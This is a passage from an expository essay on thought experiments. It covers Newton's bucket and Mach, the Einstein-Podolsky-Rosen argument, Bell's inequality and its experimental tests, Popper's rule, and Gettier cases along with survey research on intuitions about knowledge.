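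Norton agrees that we can trust a sense without knowing how it works, but he argues that everyone soon learns when eyesight fails. We judge depth badly with one eye covered, for example, and see poorly in weak light. Nobody has comparable signs that they have misperceived a law of nature. Brown could blame the failed intuition about the rod on a false assumption of symmetry, but then he would be using Norton's method to tell good thought experiments from bad ones.

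Brown does suggest another check. He follows the mathematician Kurt Gödel in comparing mathematical intuitions to observations. Mathematicians build theories on their intuitions and test the theories against further intuitions, so a mistaken intuition may eventually conflict with the others. This is a sensible way to find errors over time, but it helps a reader much less in deciding whether to believe a single thought experiment.

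Mental models might supply the mark instead. Suppose you learn that a fork is to the left of a plate and a knife is to the right of it. You can picture the three in a row and see that the fork is to the left of the knife. This inference is reliable because it works for any three objects arranged in the same way. Norton accepts such cases, since a pattern that can hold different objects is already a logic in his broad sense. But his thesis is then weaker than it first seemed. Stuart warns that it may even become trivial, because any good inference will count as an argument.

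Brown offers a picture that he thinks proves a theorem without any argument. Stack unit squares in columns of height 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n, so that they form a staircase. The staircase fills half of an n-by-n square, plus half of each of the n small squares along the diagonal. Therefore

1 + 2 + 3 + … + n = n²/2 + n/2.

Mathematicians usually prove this by induction, showing that the formula holds for 1 and that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. When Brown asks audiences of mathematicians whether they see that proof in the picture, about half say they do and half insist they don't. This is fair evidence that a picture can convince people who aren't following the standard proof. But we can trust the picture only because the same construction works for every n, so it too has a fixed structure with details anyone can change.

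Being able to picture something clearly doesn't show that it is possible. Norton imagines an electric motor that drives a generator, which powers the motor, while a shiny brass meter shows electricity left over. The machine is easy to picture but impossible. Familiar experience misleads people about the rod, as it does about lead and cork in a vacuum. At ordinary speeds, things that are parallel for one observer are, as far as anyone can tell, parallel for every other.

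### Newton's bucket and Mach's reply

Norton also collects pairs of thought experiments that reach contradictory results. In one pair, a helicopter rotor pushes a mass m of air downwards every second at speed v, which produces a lift of mv. If the rotor's radius doubles and its turning speed halves, it sweeps four times the area but moves the air at only v/2. It therefore moves 2m of air per second, and the lift is still 2m × v/2 = mv. Repeating this change forever leads to an infinitely large rotor that doesn't turn but still produces lift. The second thought experiment starts with a motionless rotor, which produces no lift at any size, so an infinitely large one should produce none either. Norton rejects the first result because lift requires moving air, and in the limit no air moves. The mistake was to assume that an endless series of possible rotors must lead to another possible one.

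The dispute over Newton's bucket is harder to settle. A bucket of water hangs from a twisted rope. When someone lets it go, the bucket spins, but at first the water stays still and its surface is flat. Gradually the water starts to turn too, until it spins with the bucket and its surface is hollow. So the surface is flat when the water moves fastest relative to the bucket, and hollow when the water isn't moving relative to the bucket. Newton concluded that the water rotates relative to absolute space, a fixed background that would exist even if it contained nothing. According to *Thought Experiments in Newton and Leibniz*, this undermined Descartes's account of motion, which held that a body moves only in relation to other bodies.

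As Bakshi (2023) points out, Newton didn't regard the bucket as a thought experiment, and anyone can try it. But he also described an experiment that can't be carried out, with two spheres joined by a cord in an otherwise empty universe. Newton thought the cord could be under tension without pulling the spheres together. He explained this by saying that the spheres were rotating relative to space itself, since there was nothing else for them to rotate relative to.

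Mach objected that the water in the bucket is also rotating relative to the earth and the stars, and that this rotation might be what makes it climb the sides. The bucket's walls may have too little mass to have a noticeable effect, so he imagined walls several leagues thick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his reply as a counter thought experiment, which changes the scenario and reaches the opposite conclusion. On this reading, a very massive ring rotating around a stationary bucket would make the water climb the sides, and the cord between Newton's two spheres would pull them together.

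Mach may not have meant to predict either result. *New Water in Old Buckets* (Patton, 2018) describes a long dispute about this. Mach wrote that we have only one universe and may not say how things would be in a different one. Norton interprets him as wanting only to describe Newton's observations without mentioning space. Patton argues that Mach's view of science allows some reasoning about imagined cases. If Norton is right, Mach denied that anyone, including Newton and himself, was entitled to a verdict about the spheres.

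When two thought experiments contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, and both may be. The contradiction doesn't show which one is wrong, or that thought experiments are worthless, just as two conflicting arguments don't show that all arguments are worthless. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares a counter thought experiment to a defence lawyer's alternative story, which only has to be plausible enough to raise a doubt. How much doubt it raises depends on how well supported the original verdict was. An invented story in which a piece of string makes two stones fall much faster would cast little doubt on Galileo's verdict, because people have seen plenty of things tied together. Newton's verdict about a universe that contains only two spheres is much easier to doubt, because nobody has seen such a universe.

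Writing out the two arguments doesn't decide between them either. Stuart observes that Newton and Mach both seem to infer the best explanation of the curved surface, so their reasoning has the same form. Norton replies that a closer look would quickly reveal that they assume different background facts. That would explain why they disagree, but someone would still have to find out whose assumptions are true, especially whether distant matter affects how bodies resist changes in their motion. Einstein took up the idea that it does while developing general relativity. He wrote to Mach that inertia comes from a kind of interaction between bodies, just as Mach's reflections on the bucket had suggested.

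## Einstein's pair of particles, a thought experiment that was later carried out

Newton's verdict about the two spheres can't be tested, since that would require an otherwise empty universe. A thought experiment that Einstein published in 1935 looked just as hard to settle, because both sides of the dispute expected the same result from every measurement they discussed. Three decades later, the physicist John Bell found a measurement that could distinguish between the two views, and laboratories have since carried it out many times.

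The dispute was about quantum theory, the physics of atoms, electrons and light. The theory describes a particle by a wave function, a mathematical expression that physicists use to calculate how likely each measurement result is. No wave function gives a particle both an exact position and an exact momentum (its mass times its velocity). Many physicists, led by Niels Bohr, thought this description was complete. On their view, a particle with an exact momentum has no definite position at all, rather than one we happen not to know.

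In *Can Quantum-Mechanical Description of Physical Reality Be Considered Complete?*, Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen (1935) argued that quantum mechanics gives an incomplete description of physical reality. They didn't dispute the theory's predictions, and used them as premises.

### The argument of 1935

Two particles, A and B, interact and then fly far apart. Quantum theory allows them to be linked so that the distance between them is fixed and their momenta always add up to zero. The theory limits how exactly a single particle's position and momentum can both be defined, but it allows the distance between two particles and their total momentum to both be exact. Measuring A's position therefore reveals B's position, and measuring A's momentum reveals B's, which is equal and opposite. The argument, slightly rearranged, runs as follows.

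1. If we can predict the value of a quantity with certainty, without disturbing the system, then that quantity is real. This is the criterion of reality.
2. By measuring A, we can predict with certainty either B's position or B's momentum, whichever we choose.
3. Once the particles are far apart, nothing that anyone does to A changes anything real about B.
4. Therefore B has both a definite position and a definite momentum.
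5. A complete theory has a counterpart for everything real.
6. No wave function gives one particle both an exact position and an exact momentum.
7. Therefore quantum theory is incomplete.

The argument depends most on premise 3, now called locality. A critic could object that nobody can measure both quantities on A at once, so only one of B's values is predictable at a time. Einstein and colleagues reply that B's properties would then depend on which quantity someone chose to measure on A, and that "no reasonable definition of reality could be expected to permit this". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen Argument in Quantum Theory* adds that Einstein and colleagues also tacitly assume that B has its own real state, separate from A's.

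Podolsky wrote the paper, and Einstein complained to the physicist Erwin Schrödinger that the formalism had obscured the main point. Einstein's own version needs only position. Before anyone measures A, the wave function gives B no particular position, but after the measurement B has one. If measuring A changed nothing about B, then B had that position all along and the wave function left it out. On this view, the particles are like a pair of gloves. If someone packs the gloves in two boxes, posts one to Tokyo and opens the other in Paris, they learn at once which glove is in Tokyo, but opening the Paris box changes nothing there.

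Einstein later described the result as a choice. Either the wave function is not a complete description, or the real states of distant objects are not independent of each other. He had no doubt that the wave function was incomplete, but the thought experiment shows only that completeness and locality can't both be true if the quantum predictions are correct.

Bohr (1935), in *Can Quantum-Mechanical Description of Physical Reality be Considered Complete?*, replied that the criterion of reality is ambiguous. He agreed that measuring A does not mechanically disturb B, but said it influences the conditions for predicting what B will do. If that counts as disturbing B, the criterion doesn't apply. The reply is obscure, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, and Bohr later regretted how inefficiently he had expressed it. On a straightforward reading, he accepted that a measurement can change what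 is real at any distance, although he had dismissed a similar idea as incomprehensible weeks before the paper appeared.

### Bell's inequality

In 1951 the physicist David Bohm described a simpler pair of particles, linked by a property called spin. Measuring spin along any direction gives one of two results, +1 or −1. If experimenters measure both particles along the same direction, they always get opposite results. That alone is no more mysterious than the gloves, because the particles could leave their source with opposite results already fixed for every direction. Bell built a simple model that works this way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bell’s Theorem* (2004) explains.

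Bell (1964), in *On the Einstein Podolsky Rosen Paradox*, then asked what happens when the experimenters measure along different directions. He proved that a theory with additional variables cannot match all the quantum predictions if it also requires that operations on one particle not affect the result for the other. Most laboratories use a version of this result that John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt published in 1969.

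At each of two stations, A and B, an experimenter chooses setting 0 or setting 1 and gets the result +1 or −1. The two results are then multiplied, which gives +1 if they agree and −1 if they differ. Let E(0,1) be the average product when A uses setting 0 and B uses setting 1, and so on. The quantity to measure is

S = E(0,0) + E(0,1) + E(1,0) − E(1,1).

Suppose each particle carries a predetermined result for each setting, and nothing done at the other station can change it. The table lists the possibilities, where A₀ is A's result at setting 0. It covers only the cases where A₀ is +1, because reversing all four results leaves every product the same.

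| A₀, A₁ | B₀, B₁ | A₀B₀ | A₀B₁ | A₁B₀ | A₁B₁ | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +, + | +, + | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| +, + | +, − | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| +, + | −, + | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| +, + | −, − | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| +, − | +, + | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +2 |
| +, − | +, − | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| +, − | −, + | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| +, − | −, − | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −2 |

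Every row gives 2 or −2. The reason is easier to see if we write S for a single pair as

A₀(B₀ + B₁) + A₁(B₀ − B₁).

The second bracket is zero if B's two results are the same, and the first is zero if they differ. The other bracket is always 2 or −2.

Nobody observes a whole row, because each particle can be measured at only one setting. But if the choice of settings is independent of which row a pair belongs to, each average comes from a fair sample of the rows. S is then an average of 2s and −2s, so it can't be greater than 2.

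The formula still can't exceed 2 if the results involve chance. Suppose that a particle has only a probability of giving +1, which depends on the state of the pair and on the setting at its own station. Each A and B in the formula then becomes an average between −1 and 1, which leaves the limit unchanged. People often describe the experiments as refuting "local realism", which suggests that we could keep locality by giving up predetermined results. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this misleading, since the limit holds without them.

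For Bohm's pair, quantum theory predicts an average product of −cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two directions of measurement. The experimenters can choose directions that are 135 degrees apart for three of the four combinations of settings and 45 degrees apart for the combination (1,1). The first three averages are then about +0.71 and the last is about −0.71, so

S = 4 × 0.707 = 2√2 ≈ 2.83.

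This is the highest value that quantum theory allows for any pair. To put it another way, suppose we want the results to agree for the first three combinations and differ for the last. Predetermined results can achieve this for at most 75 per cent of pairs on average, while quantum theory predicts about 85 per cent.

### The experiments

Bell's paper received fewer than a dozen citations in its first six years, according to the American Physical Society's short history *John Stewart Bell Quietly Rings in New Era of Quantum Theory*. The first test came in 1972, when Stuart Freedman and Clauser measured pairs of photons (particles of light) from calcium atoms for 200 hours. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that their result was 6.5 standard deviations beyond Bell's limit, far too many to put down to random error.

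A year later, Holt and Francis Pipkin did a similar experiment with mercury and got the opposite result, which stayed within Bell's limit and differed from the quantum prediction by nearly four standard deviations. Clauser repeated the experiment with a different isotope of mercury, and his result agreed with quantum theory. He suggested that stress in the glass bulb holding the vapour had distorted the earlier measurements. Real experiments can have false hidden premises too, but physicists could repeat this one and look for the fault.

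The early tests also left two loopholes. The first was that the stations might influence each other. In 1982 Alain Aspect's team in France changed the settings within about 13 nanoseconds, less than the 43 nanoseconds light needed to travel between the switches. But the switches followed a fairly regular pattern, so the particles' behaviour could in principle have been adapted to it. In 1998 a team in Innsbruck used fast random choices at stations 400 metres apart and measured S = 2.73 ± 0.02.

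The other loophole was that detectors missed most of the photons. If the chance of missing a photon depended on the setting, the recorded pairs could exceed Bell's limit even though the full set of pairs stayed within it. An experiment in 2001 avoided this by using beryllium ions, which can be detected about 98 per cent of the time, and found S = 2.25 ± 0.03. But the ions were so close together that the experiment couldn't rule out an influence between them.

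Hensen, Bernien and colleagues closed both loopholes at once in *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins* (2015). They used two electrons, each in its own diamond, in laboratories 1,280 metres apart in Delft. Each electron emitted a photon, and the two photons travelled to a third laboratory between them. A particular pattern of detections there showed that the electrons were now linked. The team counted every trial that began with this signal, so no missed particles could bias the result.

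Light takes 4.27 microseconds to cross the distance between the diamonds. Within that time, a random number generator chose each setting and the equipment finished reading each electron's spin. Links succeeded only a few times per hour, and the team collected 245 trials over 220 hours. They found S = 2.42 ± 0.20. If a local theory of the kind Bell considered were true, the chance of a violation at least this large would be about 4 per cent, even if the devices could use a record of all earlier trials.

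That is modest evidence by the standards of physics. But *Loophole-free Bell test using electron spins in diamond* (2016) reports that, less than three months later, two other groups obtained violations with widely separated photons. They used a different form of Bell's inequality, and their corresponding probabilities were 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ and 3.4 × 10⁻³¹. Teams later closed the main loopholes with atoms in 2017 and with superconducting circuits in 2023. Clauser, Aspect and Anton Zeilinger, who led the Innsbruck group, shared the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics for such work.

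### Which premise to give up

The experiments support the quantum predictions, so at least one assumption behind the bound of 2 must be false. Locality is the obvious candidate, and the conclusion Einstein favoured depends on it. Without locality, B might acquire its position only when someone measures A, in which case the wave function left nothing out before the measurement. The 1935 argument therefore no longer gives us a good reason to believe his conclusion. The conclusion could still be true, just as space could be infinite even though Lucretius's argument for it fails.

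Einstein hoped for a new theory built on quite different concepts, and did not expect to complete quantum theory by adding variables to it. New concepts wouldn't have avoided the problem, because Bell's proof assumes nothing about what the full state of a pair consists of. Any future theory that is local and meets the proof's other conditions will give the wrong value for S.

The proof also assumes that each measurement has a single result, that the measurement settings are independent of the state of the particles, and that causes come before their effects. It further assumes that when distant events are correlated, either one influences the other or something in their shared past explains the correlation. The Stanford Encyclopedia sorts the interpretations of quantum theory by which of these assumptions they reject.

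| Interpretation | What it gives up | What it keeps | Is the wave function complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Broglie–Bohm theory | Locality | Single results, independent settings | No |
| Collapse theories | A shared cause for every correlation | Single results, independent settings | Yes |
| Many worlds | Single results | Independent settings and, many supporters say, locality | Yes |
| Retrocausal theories | Causes always come first, independent settings | Single results, no direct influence faster than light | Usually no |
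| Superdeterminism | Independent settings | Single results, locality | No |

In the de Broglie–Bohm theory, the wave function is incomplete, as Einstein believed, because every particle also has a definite position at all times. However, a particle's velocity can depend on where a distant partner is at the same moment. Nobody can use this to send a message, but the theory requires a single correct answer to which distant events are simultaneous, and relativity provides none.

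In collapse theories, results are partly random, and the laws make distant results match more often than any shared cause could explain. Whether that counts as an influence depends partly on how the word is defined. In the many-worlds interpretation, every possible result occurs, each in its own world. Bell's definition of locality assumes that each measurement has a single result, so supporters of many-worlds need a new definition before they can call their view local.

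Superdeterminism preserves the most of what Einstein wanted, but it requires something in the past to have coordinated the particles with the experimenters' choices. Shimony, Horne and Clauser objected in 1976 that a doubt of this kind could be used to dismiss any experiment. A critic of a drug trial, for example, could claim that the coin tosses somehow put the patients who were going to recover anyway into the treated group. Bell largely agreed, though he said he would listen if someone produced a theory in which such coordination was inevitable. A few physicists are now trying to produce one. In 2018 one team set its instruments using light that had travelled for billions of years from distant quasars, so any coordination would have to go back at least that far.

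The experiments therefore count against locality without strictly refuting it. Another reason for caution, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, is that Einstein's locality concerns the real states of distant objects, while Bell's concerns the results of measurements. Even so, keeping Einstein's premise now means giving up something else that Einstein would have found hard to abandon.

### Popper's rule

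In 1959 the philosopher Karl Popper proposed that imaginary experiments may be used to criticise a theory but not to defend one. He added that any idealisation in a critical thought experiment must be a concession to the opponent, or at least acceptable to them. He admired Galileo's tied stones as criticism, but objected to how Bohr and Werner Heisenberg used imaginary measurements to support their own understanding of quantum theory.

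The 1935 argument does well by this standard as criticism. Einstein and his colleagues granted their opponents every quantum prediction, and Bohr agreed that measuring A does not mechanically disturb B. Einstein and his colleagues showed that nobody can consistently accept all three of those predictions, locality and the completeness of the wave function, and no later experiment has undermined that result. The argument did much worse as support for the idea that a complete theory would be local, so Popper's rule gives sensible advice here.

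But the rule doesn't separate good uses from bad ones as neatly as it seems to. An argument that refutes the claim that quantum theory is complete also establishes that it is incomplete, so the same argument criticises one view and defends its opposite. It is more useful to ask whether a thought experiment shows only that some premises conflict, or also gives a reason to reject a particular one. Galileo's readers had such a reason, because they had plenty of experience with things tied together. Einstein's readers had never observed linked particles far apart, and locality seemed safe to assume mainly because it held everywhere else.

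The rule is also too strict about using thought experiments to defend a theory. Stevin's chain strongly supports a positive law about weights on slopes, because we have so much evidence against perpetual motion. Criticism can also fail even when the critic grants what the opponent believes, since both sides may share a mistake. One of Popper's own critical thought experiments failed. He published it in 1934 against the usual understanding of the limit on position and momentum. Einstein wrote to him the next year to explain what was wrong with it, and Popper later called it a gross mistake.

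## Gettier's cases and whether an intuition about a story is evidence

Popper approved of imaginary experiments that criticise, and most philosophers think Gettier's succeeded completely. *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) took about three pages to attack the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, and most of its readers gave the definition up. Laboratories could test the predictions that Einstein's argument about the two particles relied on, but no instrument can detect whether an imaginary man knows something. Gettier's readers had only their own judgement that he doesn't, and philosophers still disagree about what kind of evidence that judgement is.

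### Smith, Jones and the ten coins

According to the definition, a person knows something if and only if it is true, the person believes it, and the person is justified in believing it. The third condition is there to exclude lucky guesses. Gettier found versions of the definition in the work of Roderick Chisholm and A. J. Ayer, and thought that Plato had perhaps accepted one. (Historians now dispute how many philosophers ever held it.)

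Gettier imagines that Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't know it. His conclusion is therefore true, but Gettier thinks it clear that Smith doesn't know it to be true.

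1. Smith is justified in believing that Jones will get the job and has ten coins in his pocket.
2. Anyone who is justified in believing one thing, and correctly deduces another from it, is justified in believing the second.
3. Smith is therefore justified in believing that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket.
4. This belief is true.
5. Smith does not know that it is true.
6. Therefore a justified true belief is not always knowledge.

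Step 1 assumes that people can be justified in believing something false. A defender of the definition could deny this and require evidence that rules out error, but then people would know almost nothing they ordinarily claim to know. Step 2 is hard to reject because deduction is one of the best ways to extend what we are justified in believing. The defender's remaining option is to dispute step 5, the verdict.

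The definition covers every possible case, so one possible exception refutes it, even though Smith never existed. Gettier therefore needed only to describe a possible case, which is much less than Lucretius needed from the spear.

Gettier's second case avoids a possible objection to the first, that Smith is really thinking about Jones when he thinks of "the man who will get the job", so his belief is false rather than luckily true. In the second case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He has no idea where his friend Brown is, but he picks Barcelona at random and deduces that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones doesn't own a Ford and is driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Hardly anyone would form such a belief, but it is true, Smith has good grounds for it, and he still doesn't seem to know it.

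### Details missing from the story

The verdict that Smith lacks knowledge goes beyond what Gettier wrote. Suppose the company's honest accountant has also told Smith that the president is superstitious and will hire only a man with exactly ten coins in his pocket. This is consistent with everything in the story. Smith still reasons from his false belief about Jones, but he now has a second, good reason for the same conclusion, so he seems to know it. Fitting Gettier's description therefore doesn't guarantee a lack of knowledge, and the argument needs a weaker premise.

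The philosopher Timothy Williamson proposed one in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007). His version runs as follows.

1. Someone could fit Gettier's description.
2. If someone did, then whoever fitted it would have a justified true belief without knowledge.
3. Therefore someone could have a justified true belief without knowledge.

Premise 2 is a counterfactual, a claim about what would happen or be true if something else were true. Such a claim can be true despite remote exceptions. A glass would break if you dropped it on a stone floor, even though someone could have put a mattress there first. On the usual account, a counterfactual concerns the possible situations that differ least from the actual world. Companies don't normally hire people for the coins in their pockets, so the case of the superstitious president is too remote to matter. Williamson concludes that we judge Gettier's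 case with the same ability we use to work out what would happen if we missed a train, not with a special philosophical faculty.

Williamson's version has an odd consequence. Suppose a real job applicant somewhere fits Gettier's description in every detail and also has inside information about a superstitious president. No possible situation is closer to the actual world than one that is part of it, so premise 2 would be false. Yet it is hard to believe that Gettier's argument depends on whether such a person exists. Williamson accepts the consequence, and points out that a philosopher who heard of the applicant could add a sentence to the story.

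In 2009, Jonathan Ichikawa and Benjamin Jarvis suggested a rival version that treats Gettier's text as a short piece of fiction. More is true in a story than its author writes down. Readers assume that the detective in a novel has lungs, for example, and that Smith has no secret source at the company. On this view, the verdict is that anyone in the situation the story describes, including these unstated details, must have a justified true belief without knowledge. The real applicant with inside information is then irrelevant, because the story isn't about anyone like him.

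This is closer to how people read the case, but it makes the verdict depend on what each reader adds. Ernest Sosa, whom Machery, Stich and colleagues (2015) quote in *Gettier Across Cultures*, uses this point to explain why people from different cultures may disagree: they may bring different assumptions to the story and so judge different situations. If that is right, apparent agreement is suspect too, since two readers could give the same answer about different situations.

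The dispute about logical form does little to weaken Gettier's argument. He needs only one possible version of the story in which Smith has a justified true belief but lacks knowledge, and anyone who worries about the accountant can stipulate that Smith has no other evidence. If a reader still thinks that Smith knows, adding more details can't settle the disagreement.

### What the evidence is

Gettier's readers judge that Smith doesn't know. The evidence against the definition might be the psychological fact that they make this judgement, or it might be what they judge to be true, that Smith doesn't know.

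When a speaker hears a new sentence, it immediately sounds right or wrong. Stich and Tobia's *Intuition and Its Critics* explains that linguists who follow Noam Chomsky treat such reactions as evidence about the grammar stored in the speaker's mind. If philosophers similarly use Gettier's story to study a concept in people's heads, then people's reactions to the story are evidence because the concept helps to cause them. If philosophers use it to study knowledge itself, the reactions are evidence only if they tend to be correct, and it is much harder to explain why they would be.

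Williamson thinks philosophers create this difficulty for themselves by treating their evidence as psychological. If they start only from the fact that people are inclined to judge that Smith doesn't know, they must then justify drawing a conclusion about knowledge from that inclination. A physicist would have a similar problem reaching conclusions about electrons if she treated only her own visual impressions as data, but she normally starts from the meter reading. Williamson holds that Gettier's readers can likewise start from the fact that Smith doesn't know, because they have learned it by applying the concept of knowledge competently.

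He supports this with a case he staged. He opened a lecture by apologising for not using PowerPoint, saying that his only attempt had been a disaster. His listeners had no reason to doubt him, and could deduce that he had never given a successful PowerPoint presentation. In fact he had never used PowerPoint, so their conclusion was true. They had a justified true belief but, it seems, not knowledge. Since nobody had to imagine anything, a critic who distrusts the verdict on Smith must distrust the way people judge who knows what in everyday life, rather than blame the imagination.

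That makes the verdict harder to dismiss, but it still needs checking. When two physicists disagree about a meter reading, they look again or use another meter. If one reader takes it as a fact that Smith doesn't know and another takes it as a fact that he does, one of them is wrong, and it becomes reasonable to ask how good each of them is at judging such cases.

### Whether philosophers rely on intuitions at all

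Some philosophers reject the question because they think philosophers have misdescribed their own methods. In *Précis of Philosophy without Intuitions*, Cappelen complains that nearly everyone in the debate assumes that philosophers rely on intuitions as evidence, and that nobody has argued for this carefully. He thinks the claim needs data, as any other claim about what philosophers do would. He therefore examined well-known arguments for signs of intuition, such as a special feeling that accompanies a judgement, or a judgement that justifies others but needs no justification itself, and reports that he found none. If he is right, surveys of people's intuitions tell us little about whether philosophical arguments are sound.

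Max Deutsch argued for a similar view in *The Myth of the Intuitive* (2015), using Gettier's paper as a main example. Gettier supports his verdict by pointing out that Smith's belief is true because of the coins in Smith's own pocket, but that Smith bases it on a count of the coins in Jones's. Gettier never uses the verdict's intuitiveness as a premise. Deutsch concludes that arguments of this kind are what justify verdicts on imagined cases.

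Chudnoff, in *The Reality of the Intuitive*, answers that an argument needn't mention the support for its premises. A scientist might refute a theory using the premise that a liquid turned blue. She doesn't add that she saw it turn blue, but she still relies on having seen it. Gettier could likewise rely on an intuition he never mentions.

Chudnoff then asks what supports the reasons that Deutsch finds in the texts. If another argument does, that argument has premises too. The chain of reasons must go on forever, go in a circle, stop at something unjustified, or stop at something that is justified without argument. Chudnoff thinks only the last can justify a belief that someone actually holds. He also denies that perception alone can end the chain, because philosophical claims are about what is necessary or true in general. He concludes that philosophers must rely on intuition somewhere,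 though not necessarily in their verdicts on cases.

Gettier's paper fits this argument well. His reason for the verdict suggests a rule that nobody can gain knowledge by reasoning from a falsehood. But that rule is too strong, as Lehrer's story about Nogot, Havit and the Ford indicated. Philosophers revised the rule and kept the verdict on Smith, so they can't have believed the verdict only because of the rule.

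Chudnoff also doubts that every apparent argument for a verdict is one. In another of Lehrer's stories, a surgeon secretly implants a device in a man called Truetemp that gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature. Lehrer says that Truetemp doesn't know the temperature, and adds that Truetemp has no idea why these thoughts occur to him. Deutsch reads this remark as an argument. Chudnoff thinks it would be a bad one, and compares it to telling someone looking at an ambiguous drawing that the old woman's nose is the young woman's jaw, which helps them see what was already there.

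Instead of appealing to intuition, Cappelen says that we know far more than we can readily bring to mind. You have probably never considered whether more than 32,184 people live in Belgium, but you know that they do. Long practice has similarly taught us a great deal about how people use names, explain actions and attribute knowledge, so we can judge a new case correctly even if we can't say how. Mach made almost the same suggestion about Stevin's chain.

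Cappelen may well be right about where the verdict comes from, and on his view perception could contribute more than Chudnoff allows. But the tacit knowledge he appeals to also produces judgements for which the person has no explicit argument. In *Intuitions, Philosophy, and Experiment* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel says that nobody can consciously reason to every premise, and reports that Cappelen accepted this in conversation, given a sufficiently broad definition of "intuition". A definition that broad also covers the judgements that tacit knowledge produces. Cappelen has a good case against a special faculty whose verdicts need no support, but he hasn't shown that it is pointless to ask how often such judgements are right. Schwitzgebel thinks that question is largely one for psychology and the study of history.

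### The calibration objection

The philosopher Robert Cummins argued in 1998 that nobody could ever find out whether such intuitions are reliable. Before scientists trust a new instrument, they calibrate it by comparing its results with something they can establish in another way. Critics who doubted what Galileo's telescope showed on the moon could point it at a distant building and then walk over to look. We can't calibrate intuitions about knowledge without another way to find out who knows what, and if we had one, such as a well-supported theory of knowledge, we would no longer need the intuitions.

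Sosa and others reply that the same objection would count against perception and memory. We can check one glance against another, or sight against touch, but we can't check the senses as a whole without using them. Anyone who tests her memory against a diary must remember that the diary is hers and what the words in it mean. If trust always required independent calibration, we could trust nothing, including the instruments that Cummins trusts.

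This reply defeats the general demand, but intuition is still harder to check than eyesight. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, one of two equal lines looks longer because of the arrowheads at its ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the illusion to show that an intuition, like an appearance, can persist in someone who firmly believes that it is false. We can check the lines with a ruler. We can also test our senses through predictions that could easily fail, such as that a hand will meet a table where we see it. Intuitions about knowledge, however, have mostly been checked against other intuitions about knowledge. Jonathan Weinberg's version of the objection is therefore that we are bad at telling when intuitions have failed, even if they are no more fallible than other sources.

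Part of the verdict on Smith can be checked independently. We could collect real beliefs that people deduced from false premises and count how many were true. Presumably few would be, which would confirm that Smith was lucky. But the count couldn't establish that this kind of luck is incompatible with knowledge, which is the part of the verdict that refutes the definition.

### How many people share the verdict

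A more modest check is to ask whether other people agree. Philosophers mostly asked each other until 2001, when Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich published a survey of American university students. In one of their stories, Bob's friend Jill has driven a Buick for many years, so Bob believes she drives an American car. He doesn't know that someone has stolen the Buick and that Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. About three quarters of the students with a Western background said that Bob "only believes" that Jill drives an American car, compared with 43 per cent of those with an East Asian background and 39 per cent of those with a South Asian background.

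The result alarmed many philosophers because it suggested that an entire branch of their subject might rest on intuitions particular to one culture. But Weinberg and his colleagues had asked only 23 students in each of the two Asian groups, so those percentages represent ten people in one group and nine in the other. Later researchers mostly failed to find the difference. In one study, 85 per cent of 27 Indian participants denied that Bob had knowledge when they read the story in stages.

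Stich himself joined a team that ran larger surveys. Machery and colleagues gave stories to people in the United States, Brazil, India and Japan, in their own languages, and analysed 245 sets of answers. In one story, Paul's wife Mary hasn't come home, so he phones a hospital, which tells him that it has admitted a Mary Jones. He rushes out to see her. The patient is another woman with the same name, but Paul's wife is in a different hospital after a heart attack. Participants were asked whether Paul knows that his wife is in hospital.

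The answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. When the team asked people to choose between "knows" and "doesn't know", most of the Bengali-speaking Indians said that the person in the story knew. The team then asked whether the person knew or only felt that they knew. Answers to this question didn't differ significantly among the four countries, and a clear majority in each denied that the person knew. The team suspect that the usual Bengali word for "know" can also mean something closer to "believe", and that the second question separates the two meanings.

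In 2017 Machery, Stich and colleagues published *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*, which analysed answers to the hospital story from 2,230 people at 24 sites, in 23 countries and 17 languages. At 23 of the sites, roughly 70 to 90 per cent of people denied that Paul knew when asked the contrastive question. These included three quarters of a sample of Nasa people in Colombia, who do not live in an industrial society. The exception was a sample of only 21 Bedouins in Israel. Men and women gave the same answers.

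The plain question again produced much less agreement. At five sites, including those in France, Italy and Iran, most people said Paul did know. Machery and colleagues prefer the contrastive question because people sometimes say "he knew" when they mean "he felt sure". Critics of an earlier study with a similar question complained that the contrastive wording pushes people towards denying knowledge. Respondents may well take "thought he knew" as a hint that Paul didn't know. Both concerns are plausible, so the true level of agreement probably lies between the two results.

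Machery and colleagues also gave people a three-question test on which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. The odds of denying that Paul knew were two to three times as high for people who got all three right as for people who got none. The team infer that people who say Paul knew are making a slip, much as readers do when they reject the sentence "The horse raced past the barn fell" as ungrammatical. The comparison is only partly convincing, because anyone can show that the sentence is grammatical by expanding it to "the horse that someone raced past the barn fell", and nobody has a comparable demonstration that Paul lacks knowledge. Conscientious people were also more willing to say that Paul knew, and it is hard to see why conscientiousness should make them better or worse judges.

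The largest study, *Registered Replication Report* (Hall, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024), used different stories and collected answers from 4,724 people in 19 countries and territories. Each participant read three stories, one with a lucky true belief, one with an ordinary true belief and one with a false belief. In the stories with a lucky true belief, someone correctly identifies a real thing surrounded by convincing fakes. Gerald, for example, points to a real barn in an area full of imitation ones. The table gives the percentage who said the person knew.

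| Story | Ordinary true belief | Lucky true belief | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darrel identifies a squirrel | 71 | 60 | 23 |
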